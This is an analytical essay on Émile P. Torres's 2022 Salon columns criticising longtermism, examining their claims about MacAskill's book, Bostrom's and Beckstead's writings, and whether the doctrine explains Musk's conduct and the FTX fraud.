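# Émile P. Torres's 2022 Salon columns on Musk, MacAskill and the FTX collapse

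## The five columns and the idea they attacked

Between 30 April and 20 November 2022, the American philosopher and historian Émile P. Torres wrote five columns about longtermism for the online magazine Salon. Longtermism is the view that making the far future go better is among the most important moral tasks facing people today. When the first column ran, few people outside a few universities and technology companies knew the word. By the end of the summer, TIME and The New Yorker had run long pieces on its best-known advocate, the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill. By the time the last column ran, Sam Bankman-Fried, one of longtermism's biggest donors, had lost his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and many of its customers had lost their savings.

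The columns drew notice partly because of this timing and partly because they went against prevailing opinion. The New Statesman (2022), in a hostile piece on MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, remarked on how much positive coverage major publications had given it. Torres told a general audience that the book's mild doctrine hid a much harsher one, and that this harsher doctrine already influenced how some very rich people used their money.

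### Torres before Salon

Torres studies how people have thought about the end of the human species, and their history of the subject, *Human Extinction*, came out in 2023. They are also a former longtermist. In 2017 they published an introduction to the study of existential risk, the field from which much of longtermism grew, and they spent several months as a visiting scholar at a Cambridge research centre devoted to existential risk.

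Torres broke with longtermism in print in July 2021, with *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* in the magazine Current Affairs. The article began with a remark by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a funder of existential-risk research, that climate change would not be an existential risk unless it ran out of control. Torres thought the remark came from a theory rather than from the comfort of being rich. If what matters most is whether humanity fulfils its potential over millions of years, then a disaster that ruins many lives but leaves civilisation able to recover is a low priority. Torres distinguished this theory from ordinary concern for future generations, which they share, with the slogan that one can care about the long term without being a longtermist. They wrote that people count equally whenever they live, and that we should make sacrifices for those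 who come later.

Torres published a second essay, *Against longtermism*, in the online magazine Aeon in October. A thread about it on the discussion site MetaFilter, *“mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life”* (2021), begins with Torres describing themself as a former longtermist who had come to see the worldview as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". Torres repeated the line in Salon the next summer.

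Torres knows the longtermist literature from the inside, which is why the columns quote it so heavily. Torres also writes with a grievance. In Current Affairs, they reported that three colleagues had backed out of joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres self-published a short critique.

### The ideas in dispute

Longtermism came out of effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how money and careers can do the most good. EA's original motive, according to a writer in The Conversation, was to help the global poor as much as possible. Its early advice included "earning to give", which means taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. Bankman-Fried became the most famous person to do this. Over time, a growing part of the movement turned from present poverty to the far future.

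In NPR's *How can we help humans thrive trillions of years from now?* (2022), MacAskill asks the reader to imagine dropping a piece of broken glass on a hiking trail. Someone will cut themselves on it, and he argues that it makes no moral difference whether that happens next week or in a thousand years. He then considers how long humanity might last. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years and ours has existed for 300,000, which would leave 700,000. The Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, and if people settle other star systems, humanity could last hundreds of trillions of years.

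Most readers will accept the broken glass example, but even one-line definitions of longtermism differ on how much weight the future should carry against the present. Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, an essay critical of Torres's later work, defines longtermism as the belief that effects on the long-term future are one of the most important considerations in ethics. FARSIGHT, a magazine about futures studies, describes longtermists as believing that we must do everything we can to maximise both the number of people yet to be born and their wellbeing. Philosophers use the name strong longtermism for the claim that the effect on the far future is the single most important consideration. Much of the dispute between Torres and their critics is over which of these views people like MacAskill really hold.

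The columns rely on several more terms. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently losing most of humanity's long-term potential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, introduced the term in 2002. Total utilitarianism is the theory that the right act is the one that produces the largest sum of well-being, counting people who do not yet exist. On that theory, creating a happy life adds to the total just as saving one does. Digital people are hypothetical conscious beings that run as computer simulations. They matter to the argument because a galaxy could hold far more of them than biological humans.

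The last term, expected value, is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A small example shows the effect of one enormous outcome. Suppose a donor can pay for one of two things.

- A health programme that will certainly save 1,000,000 people now alive. Its expected value is 1,000,000 lives.
- A research project that lowers the chance of human extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million. If humanity survives, 10¹⁴ more people (a hundred trillion) will live. The expected value is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁶, which is again 1,000,000 lives.

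The numbers in the second option come from a 2021 paper by MacAskill and the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves, which Torres quotes in Current Affairs and turns into a choice between two buttons. Torres says that, by the paper's reckoning, one would have to flip a coin to choose between them. The 10¹⁴ figure is cautious. Greaves and MacAskill also mention 10⁴⁵ digital people in the Milky Way, and with that many, the same small probability is worth 10³⁷ lives. Neither a malaria programme nor anything else that benefits only the eight billion people now alive can match that.

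The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that creating a life counts for as much as saving one, a premise of total utilitarianism that Torres finds monstrous. The second is that someone knows the project cuts the risk by one in a hundred million, rather than by a thousandth of that or not at all. Torres spends much less time on the second assumption, although a reader willing to count future people might still doubt it.

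### April to November 2022

All five columns appeared under Torres's name in Salon.

- 30 April, *Elon Musk, Twitter and the future*. Musk had just agreed to buy Twitter for about $44 billion, and Torres thought the press had missed why. Their answer was that Musk sees his companies as philanthropy toward a vast future population, perhaps 10⁵⁸ people on Bostrom's estimate, beside which his behaviour in the present hardly registers.
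- 17 July, *How Elon Musk sees the future*. This is the most philosophical of the five. Torres explains total utilitarianism at length, objects that it treats people as mere containers for value, and argues that Musk's decisions make most sense if one takes him to be a "Bostromian longtermist". The column ends with a political demand: no one should be rich enough to steer humanity's future alone.
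- 20 August, *Understanding “longtermism”*. Torres turns to the people around the idea, with unflattering sketches of Bostrom, MacAskill, Bankman-Fried, the economist Robin Hanson and the philosopher Nick Beckstead. The thesis is that the doctrine reflects the narrow circle that produced it.
- 10 September, *Selling “longtermism”*. Drawing largely on posts from the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Torres argues that its leaders manage their public image with care and keep the strangest parts of the worldview out of sight.
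- 20 November, *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about “longtermism”*. After the fall of FTX Torres separates a "moderate" longtermism, found in MacAskill's book, from a "radical" one in the founding papers. They name two dangers in the radical kind: it leads believers to neglect present suffering, and it could justify serious harm for the sake of a cosmic good.

On Salon's author page for Torres, the two Musk columns come directly after a piece illustrated with Afghanistan, Hurricane Ida and the Capitol riot. That piece must date from 2021 or soon after, so the April column was probably Torres's first for Salon in 2022, and no others appeared between it and the July column. Salon may have published another piece by Torres in the autumn.

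Torres was also writing for other publications. On 31 August The Washington Post published their essay on how artificial intelligence could accidentally wipe out humankind. Torres thought extinction risks were real, and objected in the columns to the ethics that longtermists had built around them. They wrote about climate change in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists on 22 November, and by 5 December they were writing for Truthdig.

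The columns follow the news fairly closely. When the July column ran, Musk's purchase of Twitter seemed to have fallen through, and Torres wrote that he had tried and failed, though he completed it in October. On 2 August Musk shared a recommendation of MacAskill's book with the words "Worth reading. This is a close match for my philosophy", a post that the Pakistani newspaper Daily Times reproduced. Torres had been calling Musk a longtermist for three months by then, so the remark supported a claim Torres had already made. Torres quoted it in each of the next three columns.

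The book came out two weeks after Musk's post. The economist Tyler Cowen gave the date as 16 August and called the book excellent when he introduced MacAskill on the Conversations with Tyler episode *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation* (2022). The New Statesman puts publication in September, presumably referring to the British edition. Torres's August column appeared four days after the launch and opens by listing the publicity: the New Yorker profile, an essay by MacAskill in the New York Times, the TIME cover story and Musk's post. By September Torres was calling the publicity a "media blitz" and describing it as the second phase of a campaign that had begun with the quiet courting of governments and billionaires.

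FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, and the last column ran nine days later. Torres did not claim to have predicted that particular failure, only that something very bad would come of longtermism. In an August Salon column, they had questioned Bankman-Fried's business, asking whether cryptocurrency was a Ponzi scheme. The same passage mistakenly names Beckstead as chief executive of FTX, which Bankman-Fried ran. Beckstead ran the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, as Torres had correctly said earlier in the piece. In a smaller sign of how fast things moved, the November column omits the figure of $46.1 billion in committed funding for effective altruism, which Torres had cited in April, August and September as a measure of the movement's power.

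Much of this had already appeared in Torres's 2021 essays. Bostrom's description of history's worst catastrophes as "mere ripples" is in the Current Affairs essay and in three of the five columns. So is a passage from Beckstead's 2013 dissertation on the relative importance of saving lives in rich and poor countries. The case against the doctrine hardly changed between July 2021 and November 2022. Torres's main addition in Salon was to apply it to Musk, then to the selling of MacAskill's book and finally to Bankman-Fried.

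Two claims remain to be tested. The first is that longtermism, as its founders set it out in their papers, is far more extreme than the version MacAskill offered the public. A reader can check this by comparing the book with the papers. The second is that the doctrine explains what Musk and Bankman-Fried did, which is a claim about motives and harder to settle. Torres is more careful here than the headlines suggest. In April, Torres wrote in Salon that Musk subscribes to the worldview "so far as I can tell", and in November said only that longtermism "may have led" Bankman-Fried to think a little fraud acceptable.

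## What longtermism implies, and whether MacAskill's book softens it

Torres makes the case against MacAskill's book in pieces, mostly in the August and September columns. Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. The texts that founded longtermism, chiefly Bostrom's papers and Beckstead's dissertation, make the far future the overriding priority.
2. MacAskill has written that this version is "probably right".
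3. His book defends a weaker version, in which the far future is one key priority among others.
4. He chose the weaker version because it would sell.

The first claim is sound for Beckstead, whose dissertation is titled *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. It also fits Greaves and MacAskill, who treat the short-run effects of an action as "little more than tie-breakers" in a line Torres had quoted in Current Affairs. Haydn Belfield, a defender of longtermism, accepted many of Torres's criticisms of Bostrom in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (2021), but argued that newer versions of the idea escape them, above all the one in the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice*. Nobody disputes the third claim, but the second and fourth are shakier.

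### How much the future matters, and what it should contain

In a 2019 EA Forum post about what "longtermism" should mean, MacAskill listed three views. The weakest holds that we should be particularly concerned that the long-run future goes well. The second, strong longtermism, puts long-run outcomes first, and the third holds that they are overwhelmingly important. MacAskill had at first wanted "longtermism" to mean the second view, which Torres reports he was most sympathetic to and thought "probably right", but he ended up using the word for the weakest.

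All three views concern how much weight the far future should get, not what it should look like. Someone could think that nothing matters more than humanity's survival and still hope that people spend the next billion years farming quietly. Adherents of the "radical" longtermism that Torres described in November want a more specific future, in which our descendants settle space, re-engineer themselves into something more than human and run trillions of conscious beings as simulations.

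In the August Salon column, Torres defines longtermism as the view that creating as many digital people as possible is "one of our most important moral obligations today". This definition combines a very radical future with the weakest of MacAskill's three strengths of longtermism, which shows that how radical the future is and how strong the obligation is are separate questions.

In the November column, Torres combines the two questions by identifying radical longtermism with the writings of Bostrom and Beckstead, then reporting that MacAskill finds it "probably right". But MacAskill had used those words about a ranking of priorities. The definition he endorsed doesn't mention simulations, and he had listed the "overwhelming" importance of the far future, to use Beckstead's word, as a further step.

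Torres did not invent the radical picture, though. Avital Balwit, then a researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, answered Torres's two 2021 essays at length that year, complaining that they presented one vision of the future as the aim of the whole movement. In her experience, transhumanism, the wish to improve human bodies and minds through technology, was a fringe view among longtermists, and some would be content with a peaceful humanity that stayed on Earth. Ord wants a "long reflection", in which humanity works out its values before doing anything irreversible, and Balwit read him as objecting only to keeping humanity as it is *forever*.

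In November, Torres quotes a sentence from *The Precipice* that goes further. Ord writes that reaching our full potential "would likely involve us being transformed into something beyond the humanity of today". So Ord wants to leave the choice to later generations, but he also has a view about what they should choose.

### Did MacAskill soften the idea to sell it?

Torres has good evidence that public appeal influenced how MacAskill defined "longtermism". MacAskill favored the weakest definition partly because it was "intuitively attractive to a significant proportion of the wider public", including policymakers and business leaders. Strong longtermism, by contrast, seems counterintuitive even to its supporters. He added that longtermists would get most of what they wanted if the public came to see the long-run future as one important priority. This resembles the reasoning behind an advertising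 campaign, but he published it under his own name on an open forum three years before the book came out.

MacAskill explained this more fully in August 2022 on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation he co-founded. The host asked why he called the long-term future a priority and not the overwhelming one. He answered that in practice it hardly matters yet whether society should spend 1%, 10% or more of its resources on safeguarding future generations, because it now spends perhaps 0.1%. He would be very happy with 1%. He also said he felt very confident in the weak claim, whereas the strong one was much more controversial and he was "less happy to stand up in public and defend" it.

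The practical reason works for a government, since both views imply that it should spend more than it does. It works less well for a donor with $5,000 to give. Under strong longtermism, she should look for whatever most improves the far future, while under the weaker view she may buy mosquito nets instead. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimated in 2021 that nets could save one person from malaria for that sum. Effective altruism began as advice to donors, so the difference MacAskill sets aside matters a good deal to his original audience.

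The other reason gives some support to both sides. An author who is less sure of a claim has an honest reason to keep it out of a book for the general public, and "probably right" already allowed for doubt. But the words "in public" suggest that MacAskill was also thinking about his audience. His motives look mixed, and Torres's claim in November that the explanation is "quite simply marketing" goes further than the evidence supports.

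Reich and Manuali shared Torres's suspicion. In their review of the book for the journal Democracy, they asked what to make of a philosopher who compromises an argument's logic to make it palatable, and whether philosophers should be salespeople. The movement did plan the book's publicity. According to the *Book Review* on the blog Astral Codex Ten, effective altruist leaders asked everyone in March to order copies in advance, because some publicity strategies depend on early orders. Most authors with a movement behind them would do the same, and the campaign is weak evidence about whether MacAskill believes what he wrote.

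Some of the September column's other evidence is thin. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six. Torres suspects that he picked the figure for effect, because it matches the odds of Russian roulette and is high enough to attract money without making the situation seem hopeless. Torres contrasts it with an estimate by the futurist Bruce Tonn, who put the chance of human extinction at one in tens of millions or less. The contrast shows how uncertain such numbers are, but it is not evidence of Ord's motive. The two men were also not estimating quite the same thing, since an existential catastrophe need not kill everyone.

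Torres also concludes that the movement ultimately wants to maximise "the fraction of the world's wealth controlled by longtermists". This treats one writer's premise as the whole movement's goal. The phrase comes from an article about whether longtermists should spend their money now or invest it. Its author compared the value of money with the value of converts, and found it plausible that converts mattered about as much.

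### The missing digital people

Torres makes more of an omission. The book mentions digital minds as workers who could keep research going if the population shrank, but according to Torres it doesn't discuss the huge simulated populations in MacAskill's paper with Greaves. When a Reddit user asked MacAskill whether the book covered the subject, he answered that he had "really wanted to discuss this" but had run out of space, and linked to a paper on digital minds that Bostrom co-wrote. Torres guesses that MacAskill really left it out because readers would find it too weird.

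MacAskill probably wasn't trying to hide the belief, since he called it important on Reddit and linked to further reading. Still, lack of space is not a very convincing excuse, because the book is 352 pages long and discusses cloning scientists with Einstein's abilities.

How much the omission matters depends on the arithmetic of the earlier choice between a health programme that saves 1,000,000 people and a research project that lowers the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, MacAskill's low estimate was 1,000 future people for every person alive today, or about 8 trillion.

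- With 8 trillion future people, the project is worth 8 × 10¹² × 10⁻⁸ = 80,000 lives, and the health programme wins easily.
- If humanity lasts much longer and a million people are still to come for each person now alive, the project is worth 80 million lives and beats the health programme.

The project can therefore outweigh the alternative even if we count no digital people, and MacAskill openly discusses futures long enough for that. Leaving digital people out makes longtermism sound much less strange, but the future still outweighs the present by a very large factor.

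MacAskill is also open about the premise that creating a happy life is good in itself, although his favourite example does not establish it. In that example, a hiker who drops glass on a trail harms somebody who will exist anyway. MacAskill said on the podcast that preventing extinction is different, because it only enables future people to exist rather than benefiting them. He argues that it is still worth doing. Creating a life of ten years filled with extreme suffering would clearly be bad, he reasons, so creating a wonderful life should be good. His book has a chapter on the question, which he calls one of the hardest in moral philosophy.

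Torres rejects the symmetry between killing people and preventing their births. In a reply to Balwit, Torres imagined two people whose acts take effect in 1,000 years. Joey hides a nuclear bomb that will kill a million people, and Suzy invents something that will prevent a million people from being born. If only total well-being counts, and both acts lose the same amount of it, they are equally bad. Torres thinks Joey's act is far worse, and many readers will agree. Torres therefore finds it misleading to introduce longtermism by saying that future people matter, because most people will take this to mean only that we should not harm those who come after us. This is a fair criticism of the order in which MacAskill presents his ideas, but a reader who finishes the book will also have met the harder claim about people who might never be born.

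According to Torres's September column, MacAskill told NPR that critics who dwell on digital people were "attacking a straw man". The phrase is not in NPR's written interview of 16 August, so he may have used it on air. It is a reasonable defence of the book to some extent, since MacAskill does not ask anyone in it to fill the galaxy with simulations, but a poor defence of longtermism as a whole, because MacAskill's own paper counts the simulated people.

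### The poor of today against 10⁴⁵ people

*Philosopher William MacAskill on how to do the most good* (Kleinman, 2022), the published summary of a radio conversation with MacAskill on 22 August, describes longtermism as encouraging investment against future catastrophes "even at the cost of present ones". Even this friendly account comes close to Torres's most serious moral charge, that longtermism leads people to neglect those who suffer now.

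In the August Salon column, Torres compares 1.3 billion people with 10⁴⁵ possible digital people. In the November column, Torres explains that 1.3 billion people now live in poverty, and raises the other figure to 10⁵⁸. There are so many possible digital people that even a minute chance of bringing them into existence outweighs any help for the 1.3 billion. Longtermists themselves have worried about results like this. Balwit pointed to several papers on the problem, which philosophers call fanaticism, and to Bostrom's early warnings against letting expected value alone guide action.

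Torres relies on quotations to show that longtermists accept the conclusion anyway. Balwit accused the 2021 essays of cutting away context, so it matters which of those cuts remain in the Salon columns.

Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should be priorities one to four "for standard utilitarians", but Torres's 2021 version left out those three words. Balwit objected that Bostrom was working out what one moral theory implies, and that he is not a utilitarian himself. Torres replied that they were criticizing the view, not Bostrom. Torres restores the qualifier in the July and November columns, and adds in November that about 70% of effective altruists are utilitarians. That is a reason to think the qualifier describes much of the movement, and it makes the argument better than the original.

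In November, Torres still left out part of what Bostrom wrote about a nuclear war that humanity survives. Torres cites his description of it as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind" as a sign of callousness, but omits the next sentence, where Bostrom adds that perhaps we should view both the collapse of civilisation and an existential catastrophe as "unimaginably bad outcomes". Balwit had supplied that sentence in her 2021 essay, which Torres had set out to reproduce in full in their reply. The "perhaps" makes the sentence a weaker defence than Balwit suggests, but readers needed to see it to judge whether Bostrom is callous.

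The Beckstead passage is more complicated. Beckstead wrote that saving a life in a rich country now seemed to him substantially more important than saving one in a poor country, other things being equal, because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers. Torres trims the passage in the April and August columns but quotes more of it in November, including the remark that by ordinary humanitarian standards the two lives are about equally important. Torres still introduces it as the claim that we should prioritise people in rich countries. Balwit replied that Beckstead values all lives equally in themselves and is comparing the side effects of saving them, and that other things are not equal, because a donation goes further in a poor country. If saving a life costs a hundred times as much in a rich country, the side effects would have to make saving it a hundred times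 as important before a donor should prefer to do so. Beckstead's conclusion is still unpleasant, because it makes the importance of saving people depend partly on how productive their countries are.

In the August column, Torres wrongly says that, on Greaves's reasoning, moving wealth from the rich to the poor might be less good than "transferring wealth in the opposite direction". Greaves did not say that, and the longer quotation in the November column shows that the better option she had in mind was reducing the risk of human extinction. In August, Torres also presents one of MacAskill's arguments for burning less coal, that survivors of a collapse might need it to rebuild, as *the* reason he gives. The passage Torres quotes mentions the harm from a warmer world first. The slip is awkward because the same column makes so much of MacAskill's move from "the" priority to "a" priority.

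Greaves's actual words support the charge of neglect better than the misreading did. She says that even a tiny reduction in extinction risk could do much more good than "the best things we can do in the area of global poverty". In a 2013 paper that Torres quotes, Bostrom warns more harshly against frittering away altruism on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Anyone who accepts what they say will give their next donation to something other than helping the poor.

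Balwit answered that longtermists advise on where the next donation should go, not on how society should spend all its money. By her figures, longtermist causes received about $200 million a year, while the world spends some $60 billion on ice cream. Climate change already received billions from philanthropists and hundreds of billions from governments and business, so a small group of donors could reasonably look elsewhere and still want society to spend more on it. She also thought Torres was wrong to infer indifference from the refusal to call climate change an existential risk, since a person who calls one crime a genocide and another a murder is not excusing the murder.

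She also pointed to what longtermists do with their own money. Beckstead joined Giving What We Can, a group MacAskill co-founded, in 2010, when it dealt only with global poverty. He gave thousands of dollars to the poor while writing the dissertation, as a graduate student living on about $20,000 a year. The group's members have given more than $240 million to charities, mostly in poorer countries. Beckstead's donations show that he did not ignore the poor, but they don't show what longtermism recommends, because a person can be more generous to the living than his theory requires.

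## Whether longtermism explains Musk and Bankman-Fried

Musk and Bankman-Fried both praised longtermism, and both did things that baffled or harmed other people. Torres attributes this conduct to longtermism. Their praise is weak evidence for this, because people like to praise ideas that make what they already do look good. The evidence would be stronger if either man had stated the belief before he acted, or had made a choice we would not expect from greed or vanity. Testimony from people who heard him reason in private would be stronger still.

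### Musk's words and Musk's money

In the April Salon column, Torres cites Musk's donations as part of the evidence. Musk had given millions of dollars to the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on the dangers of powerful technology, and, Torres says, similar sums to Bostrom's institute at Oxford and the existential-risk centre at Cambridge. Torres interprets the rest of Musk's career the same way. On this reading, Mars is a stepping stone to other stars, Musk's brain-implant company Neuralink could "jump-start the next stage of human evolution", and falling birth rates alarm him because Earth needs enough people to populate Mars.

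In the July Salon column, Torres also cites a post that Musk retweeted on 24 May 2022. It linked to Bostrom's paper "Astronomical Waste" and called it "Likely the most important paper ever written". Torres grants that a retweet isn't always an endorsement, but thinks this one "sure looks like" it. They also connect Musk's remark that richer people have fewer children to Bostrom's worry about "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people will outbreed more intelligent ones. That link is weak because Musk was talking about wealth, and Torres admits that Musk had not used the language of "less desirable" people.

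The case that longtermism explains Musk's actions is strongest on artificial intelligence. He recommended Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* soon after it came out in 2014, before giving the Future of Life Institute $10 million for AI safety research early the next year. But a person can fear a machine that might kill everyone now alive without caring about 10⁵⁸ future people.

Musk founded his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2002, a year before Bostrom published "Astronomical Waste", so he can't have got the idea of going to Mars from that paper. In a review of Ashlee Vance's biography, The New York Review of Books quotes Musk's recollection that he thought his first space project worth the money "with no expectation of financial return". This gives Torres some support, since it suggests a motive other than profit. But when Musk called MacAskill's book "a close match for my philosophy", he may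 simply have recognised opinions he already held.

His own account of those opinions differs from Bostrom's. In a TED interview that Torres quotes in July, Musk said his "driving philosophy" was to expand consciousness, "biological and digital", so that we can better understand the universe. Going by this interview, Musk wants more minds because they will ask better questions, whereas a total utilitarian wants them because their lives are good. The following year he founded the AI company xAI and announced that its goal was to understand the true nature of the universe. He had stated his belief before he founded the company, but it wasn't quite the belief Torres attributes to him.

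Longtermism explains Musk's purchase of Twitter less well than Torres suggests. Musk did say the purchase was about "the future of civilization". But Balwit puts spending on all longtermist causes at about $200 million a year, and at that rate the $44 billion price would have funded them for 220 years. Someone who took Bostrom's priorities literally would have had much better uses for the money.

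Torres uses longtermism to explain opposite attitudes to climate change. In April, they say Musk wants to fix the climate because a runaway greenhouse effect might end humanity before it reaches Mars. In November, they say longtermism is why Tallinn and others are not very worried about the climate, since a runaway effect is so unlikely. If the same doctrine can lead one man to build electric cars and another to worry little about the climate, we can't infer much from either response about who holds it.

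### "Astronomical Waste" and the hurry to Mars

Torres uses the retweeted paper, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), to explain Musk's haste. In it, Bostrom calculates what humanity loses by settling space later than it could. He estimates how many simulated people the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, could support.

- The supercluster has about 10¹³ stars.
- Computers powered by one star could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, which makes 10⁵⁵ for all the stars together.
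- A human brain performs about 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the computers could run 10⁵⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds at once.

If each mind lives for about a century, every century of delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives. A century has roughly 3 × 10⁹ seconds, so the loss is about 3 × 10²⁸ lives per second, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹. He also gives a version without computers, in which 10 billion biological humans live around each star and the loss is still more than 10¹³ lives per second.

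Torres concludes from Bostrom's paper that a utilitarian must colonise space as soon as possible, which "of course fits with Elon Musk's rush to build colonies on Mars". But Bostrom raises this conclusion and then writes that "the true lesson is a different one", because whether we settle space at all matters far more than when. He argues that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

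Suppose a settled supercluster would support life for a billion years. One percent of that is 10 million years, so cutting the risk of losing everything by one percentage point makes up for a delay that long. Getting there ten years sooner adds only a hundred-millionth of the total, so a programme that saves a decade but raises the risk of extinction by more than one in a hundred million does more harm than good.

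Torres reports that Bostrom thought reducing risk "even more important" than speed, but they still draw the inference about Mars. They also say that colonising space comes fifth on the longtermist list of priorities. In his paper, Bostrom gives the first four places to reducing existential risk and doesn't mention a fifth. Other longtermists have mostly followed him in putting risk reduction ahead of speed. According to the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who use that phrase usually mean the cost of failing to expand into space rather than the cost of delay.

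The inference could still hold if Musk wants a colony soon as insurance, so that some people survive a catastrophe on Earth. Haste would then itself reduce risk. MacAskill rejects this idea. In *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism*, when the political scientist Yascha Mounk brought up Mars, MacAskill said he knew no effective altruist who thought settling it should be a priority, and he called the arguments for a backup there "very bad". He said a refuge on the seabed, underground or in Antarctica would be cheaper and better, and that by the time people could build a self-sustaining colony, humanity would already have come through more of the dangers. Musk may still sincerely believe in the backup, and longtermism could motivate him even if he applies it badly.

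One part of Bostrom's paper fits Musk's impatience better. Bostrom considers a utilitarian who cares about people who exist, or will exist anyway, but sees no value in creating extra ones. This person has a reason to hurry, because people now alive must live long enough to benefit from new technology. Musk told his followers that humanity would reach Mars "in your lifetime", and he wants a million people there by 2050, when he will be 79. He seems to care more about seeing this happen than about how many people could one day live in distant galaxies.

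### An excuse or a motive?

Longtermists disagree about whether Musk is one of them. In the EA Forum discussion *Longtermists are perceived as power-seeking*, one person calls Musk and the investor Peter Thiel longtermism-adjacent, and another replies that both are clearly longtermists because they have built their lives around influencing the long-term future. By that broad standard, Torres is right about Musk. But neither that standard nor the weak definition in MacAskill's book includes total utilitarianism.

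MacAskill replied in an interview with Wired that any moral view can be co-opted. This is true, but it concedes quite a lot. If a billionaire can use longtermism as cover for what he wanted to do anyway, it's reasonable to ask whether it makes especially good cover. Torres thinks it does, and wrote in April that it appeals to the rich because it gives them an excuse not to worry too much about poverty and a reason to think they are morally better for it. This is more plausible than the claim about motives, because a belief can lead someone to dismiss criticism without having caused any of the choices being criticised.

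The historian Quinn Slobodian and the writer Ben Tarnoff offered a rival account of Musk in their 2026 book *Muskism*. *Elon Musk is remaking the world like Henry Ford before him* (2026), an article from the University of Technology Sydney, describes how they link Musk, like Ford, to something far bigger that he has built. According to The New Republic, they argue that Musk's vision might win out in a world that is becoming more digital and less globalised. Their account focuses on factories, governments and markets, while Torres's focuses on moral philosophy. The magazine also suggests that Musk may post to his 240 million followers simply because it flatters his ego.

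Torres claimed in April that longtermism explains Musk's actions "better than any of the alternatives", but tested hardly any alternatives in the columns. An interest in science fiction, a wish for fame and an early fear of AI would also predict most of Musk's career.

### FTX and the argument about means

Bankman-Fried supports Torres's argument better than Musk does, because his ties to the movement were real and came before his fortune. MacAskill introduced him to effective altruism when Bankman-Fried was a student, and he went into finance to earn money to give away.

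FTX customers deposited money to trade cryptocurrency, and Bankman-Fried moved billions of dollars of it to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also controlled. In November 2022, a leaked Alameda balance sheet and a rival's decision to sell FTX's own token frightened customers into withdrawing their deposits, and FTX could not pay them all. *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (Neumeister, 2026) reports that customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion.

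In the November column, Torres argues that radical longtermism combines a utopia of almost unlimited value with the belief that the ends justify the means. They draw on the psychologist Steven Pinker's point that most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but if the number saved is infinite, it becomes hard to say how many deaths would be too many.

Torres's most vivid example comes from Olle Häggström, a mathematician generally sympathetic to longtermism. The American president learns that somebody in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where he is, so the president must decide whether to kill everyone in Germany to stop him. With the figure of 10¹⁴ future people from Greaves and MacAskill's paper, the expected loss from the threat is 10¹⁴ × 10⁻⁶ = 100 million lives,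 which is more than Germany's population of about 84 million. In his book, MacAskill puts the number of future people at 80 trillion if humanity keeps its present size and lasts as long as a typical mammal species. The expected loss is then 80 million lives, slightly fewer than the attack would take, so the same reasoning would not justify the attack. With Bostrom's figure of 10⁵⁸, the expected loss would far exceed Germany's population, and the reasoning would justify it.

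The calculation leaves out the obvious danger that the attack would start a nuclear war, which might itself end humanity. MacAskill makes a similar general point in *What We Owe the Future*, where he writes that calculations justifying a harmful act by its good consequences are almost never correct in practice, and that it is plausibly wrong to do harm even when the outcome would be best. He repeated this publicly on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy. Torres should have mentioned the passage in the November column, since it bears on the charge and MacAskill wrote it before the collapse. But "almost never" allows exceptions, so the rule does not restrain someone who thinks his own case is an exception.

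Torres then applies the argument to Bankman-Fried, who had told The New Yorker that his "all-in commitment" was to longtermism and that he was never interested in helping the global poor. Bankman-Fried also said he was trying to maximise "aggregate net happiness in the world". Torres concludes that longtermism "may have led him to believe that a little fraud" was acceptable.

The subheading is worded far less carefully: "I'm not surprised that longtermism led to fraud, corruption and disaster". Editors often write these lines, so Torres may not have chosen it, though it is in the first person. The column appeared about three weeks before authorities arrested and charged Bankman-Fried. Torres allowed that Bankman-Fried might not have committed fraud, but called FTX a "Ponzi scheme" in the last paragraph.

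### What the trial added

Torres doesn't discuss the messages between Bankman-Fried and the journalist Kelsey Piper that Vox published on 16 November, four days before the column. Piper asked whether the ethics stuff was "mostly a front", and Bankman-Fried agreed that a lot of it was. His answer seems to favour self-interest over any philosophy as the explanation for his conduct. But he might have been disowning ordinary scruples about honesty, which a strict utilitarian could also regard as a front, rather than the goal of doing the most good.

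Bankman-Fried's trial in 2023 made this second reading more likely. Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda and had been his girlfriend, testified that he called himself a utilitarian. She said he believed that what mattered was producing the most good, and that rules against lying and stealing didn't fit into that view. She also said that working with him had made her more willing to lie and steal. Her testimony should be treated with some caution, because she had pleaded guilty and was cooperating with prosecutors in the hope of a lighter sentence. Even so, it is the best evidence so far for Torres's argument, because she was close to him and described how he reasoned while the fraud was going on.

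Ellison's account supports only half of the argument, however. She described a utilitarian who had no use for rules. Bankman-Fried could have reasoned the same way if he had wanted every dollar to go to malaria nets or to helping chickens in factory farms.

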